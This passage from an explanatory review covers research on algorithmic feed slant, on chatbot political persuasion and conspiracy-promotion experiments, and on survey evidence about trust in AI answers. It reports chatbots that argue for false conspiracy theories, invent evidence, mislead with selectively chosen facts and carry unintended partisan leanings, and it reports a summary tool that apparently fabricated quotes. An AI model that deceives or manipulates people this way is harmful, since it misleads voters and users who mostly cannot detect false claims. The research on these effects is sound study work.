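The experiment is more than three years old, and X can change its algorithm at any time. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test of what the feed shows. In the weeks after the November 2024 election, the researchers ran 1,120 X accounts, using language models to play users with different backgrounds and politics. The "For You" feed still contained more right-leaning content than the chronological feed. The increase in left-leaning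 content was not significant, and accounts playing right-leaning users saw less of it. These results suggest that the slant lasted until at least late 2024, but software accounts cannot show whether it was still changing people's minds.

### Did X intend the slant?

Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when Gauthier and colleagues began their study, but he did not publicly endorse Trump until about a year later. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. His ownership therefore cannot be the only reason the algorithm favours such content.

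The slant might be a by-product of ranking by engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which happened to be more conservative content in the US in 2023. The posts X's algorithm chose averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which fits his explanation. The same algorithm might favour the left in another country.

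But popularity does not rule out a deliberate preference, because a company could promote engaging posts and also boost some accounts. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether X ranked conservative and liberal posts equally when their predicted engagement was the same. Only X can see all of those predictions, so the evidence of intent is weaker than it is for the changes to Grok's system prompt. But a feed built to hold attention could be manipulative under Klenk's account of manipulation, even without political intent.

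### Demoting hostile posts

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) describes an experiment that changed only how often people saw hostile political posts. The researchers did this without X's help, using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four.

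The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with posts flagged as hostile pushed far down their feeds, and others spent it with more of these posts added. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds had not changed, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X.

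Piccardi and colleagues equate the improvement to reversing about three years of growing hostility between the parties in the US. That comparison makes a two-degree change sound dramatic, and they measured the change only a day after the experiment ended. They also excluded people who saw little political content. Still, ranking clearly affected how participants felt about their political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues may have found no such effect because switching feeds changed the overall mix of posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%.

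A longer experiment suggests that such effects are small but can last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. One promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults, and another added reliable news. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence.

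Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so reducing hostility does not necessarily drive users away. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there. People writing posts also had the same reasons as before to write for the old algorithms. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, writers might adapt and the effect could grow. Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people cannot measure this, so they may underestimate the harm that existing algorithms do.

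### Search results

The order of search results can influence people too. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named this the "search engine manipulation effect" and argued that it could affect elections. In their experiments, they arranged search results to favour one candidate. The experiments are evidence that a biased search engine could influence people, but not that Google or any other company has arranged its results this way.

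Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalised results mostly show people views they already hold. These findings are reassuring about personalisation, but they do not rule out the danger that Epstein and Robertson described. A search engine that showed every voter the same slanted list would not create filter bubbles, but it could still influence an election.

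## How far can a chatbot change someone's mind, and does truth give it an advantage?

A chatbot, unlike a ranking algorithm, can write an argument for one reader, answer her objections and continue as long as she replies. In experiments, about ten minutes of conversation tends to move people's views on a political issue by around ten points on a 100-point scale. The effect is smaller for views of famous candidates, and most of it fades within months. True claims do not reliably persuade people more than false ones, because readers mostly cannot tell them apart.

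### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their final ratings were on average 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

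The researchers also varied four things that might make a model more persuasive. The last column of the table shows how many points each one added.

| Lever | What the researchers changed | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | The model had information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Post-training | A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 for freely available models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
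| Prompting | Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but a developer's own post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They predicted a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An ordinary update could therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive, whether or not the developer intended it.

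Post-training also helps people who cannot afford the largest models. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group could run a model like this on its own computers, where no company's safeguards apply.

Personalisation did little to make messages more persuasive, although many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to each voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies disagree about whether conversation helps. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The difference was only about three points,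 which a smaller study could easily miss.

### More facts, less accuracy

The most persuasive models packed the most information into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to people's moral values, made models less persuasive than just instructing them to be persuasive.

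Arguing from facts is rational persuasion rather than manipulation only if the facts are true. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings matched those of professionals fairly well, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy was 62%, down from 78% under other instructions. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, attributes the drop to a chatbot eventually running out of good facts when it has to keep producing them.

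The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by about 16 points, or about 26 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) would be inaccurate. An average conversation in the study had about six checkable claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a developer could make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, but it also means that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones.

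In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who argue professionally or competitively. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI average.

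The AI models' main advantage was speed. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to slower replies of roughly human length, the two sides tied. According to Science News, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington suspects that a chatbot's facts persuade people because people see humans as more fallible than machines. The tie makes quantity a better explanation, especially since nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

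Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

### Candidates in three countries

Changing someone's mind about a candidate is harder than changing it about an issue, at least if they already know the candidate well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

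In the US, people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News instead reports that the pro-Trump chatbot had the larger effect. The study's detailed results fit Waldron's version better, because the gap between the two chatbots was larger among people who preferred Trump.

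Most Americans whose views shifted by a few points did not change their vote. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and talking to the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4.

Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had much more influence on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. The sample is small, but the gap is nearly eight times the one between the Harris and Trump chatbots.

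This study also has better evidence that facts are what persuade people, because the researchers told some chatbots not to use any. With that instruction, the gap between the rival chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no significant difference, which agrees with the British results.

#### How long did it last?

Vargiu and Nai (2025) say in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the US effect remained a month later. That figure comes from an indirect test of whether people whose views had moved most during the conversation were still further from where they started. When Lin and colleagues compared the two groups' preferences again, the gap was 26% of its original size and no longer statistically significant. Fewer people took part in the follow-up, so it could have missed a real effect, but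 the evidence that the US effect lasted is still weaker than the one-third figure suggests.

#### Were the right-wing chatbots less accurate?

In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made less accurate claims than those that supported the opponent. The gap on a 100-point accuracy scale was 22.5 points in the US, about 6 in Poland and between 3 and 5 in Canada. The same pattern appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening messages for the US candidates. Gordon Pennycook, another senior researcher on the study, told Waldron that the pattern resembles the one on social media, where right-wing users share more inaccurate information.

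An AI model did the fact-checking, so its bias could have caused the gap. The researchers compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles, and the two agreed well. They also asked 801 Democrats and Republicans about its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements, and the average response to each verdict was agreement. The second test is weaker than it sounds, because people could see the verdict they were judging.

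The fact-checker also scored some opinions as false. It gave zero out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity, largely because they were one-sided. A low score does not always mean the chatbot got a fact wrong, so the 22.5-point gap is a poor estimate of how many more false claims the pro-Trump chatbot made.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

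Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether truth has an advantage than political issues, which often have reasonable arguments on both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About 91% of the theories were false. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after a chatbot argued either for or against it.

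The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
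| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no clear advantage in the first two experiments. The differences in size between +13.6 and −12.1, and between +11.9 and −12.9, are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's safeguards also did almost nothing, since the ordinary version argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to.

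Truth had one advantage that doesn't show up in the average. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot made many people slightly more willing to believe the theory, while the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

#### Can developers give the truth an advantage?

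Telling the chatbots to use only accurate claims cut the misleading chatbot's effect by more than half but barely changed the other chatbot's. This was partly because the misleading chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those cases. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it was without the instruction.

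It still raised belief, because a chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims. Like Tarsney's news channel with its crime reports, a chatbot can pick out the suspicious details of an event and leave out the ordinary explanation.

GPT-5.2 went further without any special instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied, so whether a model complies seems to depend on its developer's choices. It isn't clear that false claims made those three persuasive. Claude raised belief the most but had the smallest share of false claims for the theories, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

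#### Corrections and trust

After the first experiment, a second chatbot told people that the first chatbot had misled them, then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. This shows the harm was reversible, but the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had read. Someone who uses a misleading chatbot outside a study is unlikely to get such a correction.

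The misleading chatbot also increased people's trust in generative AI more than the accurate one did. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points after the misleading chatbot argued for their theory and by 0.37 after the accurate one argued against it. People thought the misleading chatbot's arguments were stronger and did not consider it any more biased. One reason may be that they already found the theory somewhat plausible, so the accurate chatbot had to contradict them. However, a combined analysis of all four experiments found slightly higher trust and ratings for the accurate chatbot. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, so the finding about trust is less secure than the one about belief.

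People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts about their theory and said whether they would post them. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, that share rose by much less, if at all. If real posts follow the same pattern, misleading chatbots would change private beliefs more than public discussion.

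#### When few facts exist

Accurate chatbots may need fewer facts than these results suggest. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested chatbots within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the event lowered belief in them by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. It also worked better than a list of the known facts.

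After the assassination attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the chatbot used fewer facts than usual. It more often urged people to wait for evidence and asked what would support their suspicions. The researchers did not test a chatbot that argued for the theories, so nobody knows which side would have been more persuasive while facts were scarce.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months later, participants in the Trump experiment who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

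### Influence nobody asked for

All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade, but a model can also influence people through a leaning its developer never intended. Potter and colleagues found that most models preferred the Democratic nominee in 2024. They also had 935 registered US voters discuss the candidates with a model. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

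A biased writing assistant can change its users' opinions as well as what they write. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts tended to favour that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Most of them did not notice the assistant's bias.

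AI can help people write without changing their opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people suggestions for wording their messages in divisive political conversations. Their partners reported better conversations, and neither side's policy positions changed. The two experiments differed in many ways, but together they suggest that a slant in the AI's suggestions affects opinions more than the writing help itself does.

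*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Fisher's research suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are also harder to influence. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were more resistant, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. These are correlations, so they do not show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

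People can more easily guard against a chatbot that announces its purpose. Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University gave Science News the example of someone who asks for dinner ideas and is told that one of the dishes is Kamala Harris's favourite. None of the experiments above tested a remark like that. Its effect on any one person would presumably be tiny, but a popular chatbot could repeat it to millions.

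### From experiments to elections

Participants in the experiments on political issues and candidates had signed up for a study. In the comparison with debaters, they earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns could expect to hold a voter's attention that long. In the larger British experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for an average of seven. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, although they had already set aside time for a survey.

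The people who would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot may also be unusual. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Lin and colleagues' paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. Supporters might also be more willing to talk to it than opponents, in which case the chatbot would mostly increase turnout. Each US chatbot made its own candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, which is some evidence for that kind of effect.

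Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A campaign that hid its intent might persuade more people, so this difference between the experiments and real life could make the real effect larger, even if others make it smaller.

A rough estimate of the effect on an election has to account for how many people a chatbot reaches and how much of the effect survives until they vote:

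change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign got 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot a month before election day. If the chatbot had the 2.1-point effect found in the US experiment and a third of that lasted, the candidate's share would rise by 0.05 × 2.1 × 1/3, or about 0.035 points. That is 35 votes per 100,000, enough to matter only in an extremely close race. The effect of about 5 points found in Canada would give roughly 80 votes per 100,000. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one point, according to Vargiu and Nai, but it reaches people who would never agree to a conversation about politics.

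The number of people reached is the biggest unknown in this calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note in their study of debaters that the audience for online content varies far more than its persuasiveness. A less persuasive message can therefore matter more if far more people see it.

The effect also fades with time. In the larger British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though it was still detectable, unlike that of the human persuaders. A single conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on a November election. Many people already talk to chatbots repeatedly, but none of these studies tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

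A chatbot's effect on behaviour can fade as quickly as its effect on opinion. The same researchers had an AI model and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When participants got another bonus about four and a half months later, neither appeal still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

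#### Would rival chatbots cancel out?

If both campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence might cancel out. This is only a guess, because no one in the election experiments talked to chatbots from both sides. The closest evidence is the correction in the first conspiracy experiment, which more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. But that second chatbot had an unusual advantage, because it could truthfully tell people that the first had deceived them.

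For the effects to cancel out, both sides would also need to reach the same voters and have access to equally good models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusals to argue for false conspiracy theories are a welcome use of that control, but a developer could also use it against a candidate.

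#### Evidence from 2026

Hackenburg and colleagues say that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Their sources include a July 2026 NPR report on political texting and a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. They cite these sources as evidence that the practice exists, not that it changed any votes.

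The experiments above measured opinions, intentions and small donations, but not votes. A campaign could study voting by having its chatbot text a random half of the voters on its list. Public records would show whether that half voted more often, and the campaign could survey both halves after the election about whom they chose. The comparison should include everyone the chatbot texted, even those who never replied, because some voters would ignore the texts in a real campaign too.

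## Is public trust in AI answers falling?

People have become warier of AI in general, but it isn't clear that they trust AI answers less than they used to. Most surveys about AI answers cover only a single year, and the surveys that show a change over time covered broader topics.

### What would count as a fall in trust?

To show that trust has fallen, researchers need to ask comparable groups of people the same question at least twice. According to the EBU and BBC, BBC research in 2025 found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In 2026 an international survey found that 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. These two figures cannot establish a decline, because the surveys covered different countries and asked about different tasks.

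The question also has to mean the same thing to people both times. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, the most common answer. Hardly anyone would have given that answer before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so people who told a pollster that year that they trusted "AI" were probably thinking of something else.

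### Surveys that asked twice

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to passing the test. The University of Melbourne researchers, funded by the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed the same 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the countries, including Japan, where it dropped from 43% to 21%.

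The percentages make the change look larger than the averages do. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0, which is the neutral midpoint. Anyone above the midpoint counts as willing, so a person who drops one step from "somewhat willing" to neutral lowers the percentage as much as someone who loses all trust. The researchers surveyed a new sample each time and advise treating the changes as broad trends.

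A bigger problem is that the comparison combines questions about AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources, but none about AI answers. The researchers first asked about generative AI in 2024, when 44% of people across 47 countries were willing to trust it, almost the same as the 45% for AI in general. The fall may therefore extend to chatbots, but nobody can tell until the researchers ask about generative AI again.

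Their measure of trustworthiness also combines accuracy with safety, privacy and fairness. In 2024, 65% of people thought AI systems were technically capable of giving accurate and useful results, but only 52% thought they were safe and ethical. Someone worried about data privacy might give AI a lower score while believing its answers as much as before.

In both of Pew's surveys on the question, in 2024 and 2026, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans but rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Opinions about the government's ability to regulate AI shifted in the same directions, but more sharply. Among Democrats, the share with little or no confidence in it rose from 54% to 74%. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains more of these shifts than the behavior of chatbots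 does.

| Survey | What it measured | First figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 17 countries | Willing to rely on AI | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 17 countries | Consider AI trustworthy | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024) |
| Pew Research Center, US | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center, US | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |

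### Who trusts news from chatbots?

The 20% figure comes from the Digital News Report 2026, an annual survey of news audiences in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that the share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Pew found that 13% of US adults get news from chatbots, but that figure includes people who do so less than weekly.

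The institute compares the 20% who trust news from chatbots with the 37% who trust most news most of the time. This fairly summarizes how people feel about the two, but many respondents have read news from a range of outlets for decades and have never asked a chatbot for any. People who don't say they trust a source may also have no opinion of it, rather than distrusting it. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about generative AI, 37% were unwilling to trust it and another 19% were neutral.

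Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news that chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. "Users" almost certainly means people who use chatbots for news. If it meant everyone who uses them for any purpose, overall trust would be well above 20%. For example, *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 34% of people across six countries used generative AI weekly. If 34% of people were users, overall trust would be about 26%.

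The figures on clicking through to sources are also easy to misread. Across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But these are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all. Four out of nine is 44%, so nearly half of chatbot news users say they regularly click through. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.)

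These are self-reports, and the institute warns that people may give the answer that sounds more responsible. Among those who click through, chatbot users are less likely than search users to say they want more detail (51% against 59%), and more likely to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. This suggests that many people who use chatbots for news have some doubts about what they read.

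### How a growing audience changes the average

Overall trust is an average of two very different groups, so it can change when people move between them:

overall trust = (share who are users × trust among users) + (share who are non-users × trust among non-users)

Suppose 10 out of 100 people use chatbots for news and 44% of those users, or 4.4 people, trust it. If 20 of the 100 people trust it overall, the other 15.6 must be among the 90 non-users. That is about 17% of non-users, which matches the institute's figure.

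Suppose that the number of users rises to 30 in every 100 people, while trust stays at 44% among users and 17% among non-users. Overall trust rises to about 25%. Newspapers could report that public trust in AI was growing, although neither group had become more trusting.

Some people would have changed their minds, however. Of the 20 new users, only three or four would have trusted chatbot news beforehand, and about nine would trust it afterwards. If the new users kept their old opinions instead, overall trust would stay at 20%, but trust among users would fall from 44% to 26%. A survey of users alone would then seem to show that many people had lost trust, even though nobody had.

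The last row of the table shows what would happen if chatbots attracted people who already trusted them, with 10 of the 20 newcomers trusting chatbots before they joined.

| Scenario | Users | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| Newcomers become as trusting as existing users | 30% | 44% | 17% | 25% |
| Typical non-users join and keep their opinions | 30% | 26% | 17% | 20% |
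| More trusting non-users join first and keep their opinions | 30% | 48% | 8% | 20% |

In the last two scenarios, trust falls sharply in one group even though nobody changes their mind. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a change of opinion by asking the same people again and recording when each starts using chatbots. Pew recruits from a standing panel, so it may be able to do this.

### Why can use and distrust grow together?

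Use of AI has grown quickly while attitudes toward it have become more negative. Simon and colleagues found that weekly use of generative AI in their six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The real growth may be larger because Pew changed its question. It first asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which included those who had tried one once and given up, and later asked whether they ever use one.

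Use of AI can rise while trust in it falls, even though people who trust AI more also use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, and the Reuters Institute found that chatbot use for news is higher in countries where trust is higher. But those results compare people or countries at a single moment, so they don't rule out something else raising everyone's use over time as their trust declines.

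Convenience may be one reason people use AI. Among people who use chatbots for news, 39% say they do so because AI is faster than other ways of getting it. Pressure at work may be another reason. Half of the employees in the 2024 survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. In the 17 countries, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in it fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of seven.

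People can also find chatbots useful while expecting AI to harm society. In Pew's 2026 survey, 28% of US adults said chatbots helped them stay informed, and 5% said chatbots made them less informed. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so more than half of users said they helped. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect.

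Some people read AI answers without deciding to. Pew found that 60% of US adults read AI summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are much less closely linked for social media than for chatbots, probably because people come across news on social media while doing something else. If that explanation is right, the link should weaken for AI too as companies add AI answers to products people already use.

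Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell because experience with AI taught people its limits. Given how often AI answers are wrong, that would make people's trust better calibrated. However, the people with the most experience of chatbot news are more than twice as likely to trust it as everyone else. Experience could still lower trust if people who distrust chatbots stop using them or never start. Gottfried and colleagues found that concern about accuracy was among the main reasons non-users gave for not using chatbots, behind lack of interest and concern about privacy. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes people as becoming less trusting "as adoption has increased", which is accurate but doesn't show that using AI made anyone trust it less.

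### Whom do people blame for a wrong summary?

When an AI summary misreports a news story, readers may blame the AI company, the publisher named in the summary, or both. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports the results of a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK. In the survey, 36% thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% thought the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules, and 23% thought news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the AI introduced the error.

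More people blamed publishers when asked about them specifically, with 35% agreeing that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. That figure may be a little high, because people tend to agree with pollsters' statements. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* found similarly mixed views among UK adults. In its survey, 63% looked to the government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

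The BBC's research also found that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. 35% would hold the source responsible, so some people would apparently trust an outlet less because of a mistake they didn't consider its fault.

This seems particularly unfair to publishers when the AI has made up the material, as Perplexity apparently did with two quotes in the EBU study. A reader who later learned that a quote was false could easily conclude that the outlet had invented it.

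As with the EBU study, the BBC has an interest in these results. The 42% is also based on people's guesses about how they would react, and many readers would never discover the error. A more convincing test would show people an AI summary that misquotes a named outlet, tell a random half of them about the mistake, and then ask everyone how much they trust the outlet and the chatbot. If the outlet lost more trust than the chatbot, AI errors could be reducing trust in news with little effect on the results of surveys about AI.

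## Do people rely on AI answers more than they should?

Many people do, at least when the answer is wrong. In experiments, people often accept false AI answers that they could have checked. They also reject some true ones, so being more suspicious of AI would not necessarily leave them better informed. Surveys that ask people how much they trust AI can't show this, because they don't measure whether people accept a particular answer.

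### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on this question began before chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, and paid them according to how accurate the chosen forecasts were. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

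*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were making estimates about an image or predicting a song's popularity. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

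The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general, when it is about how people react after seeing one make a mistake. Someone could prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it fail. Events soon show whether a forecast was right, but a person who gets a false answer from a chatbot may never find out, and so may never stop relying on it.

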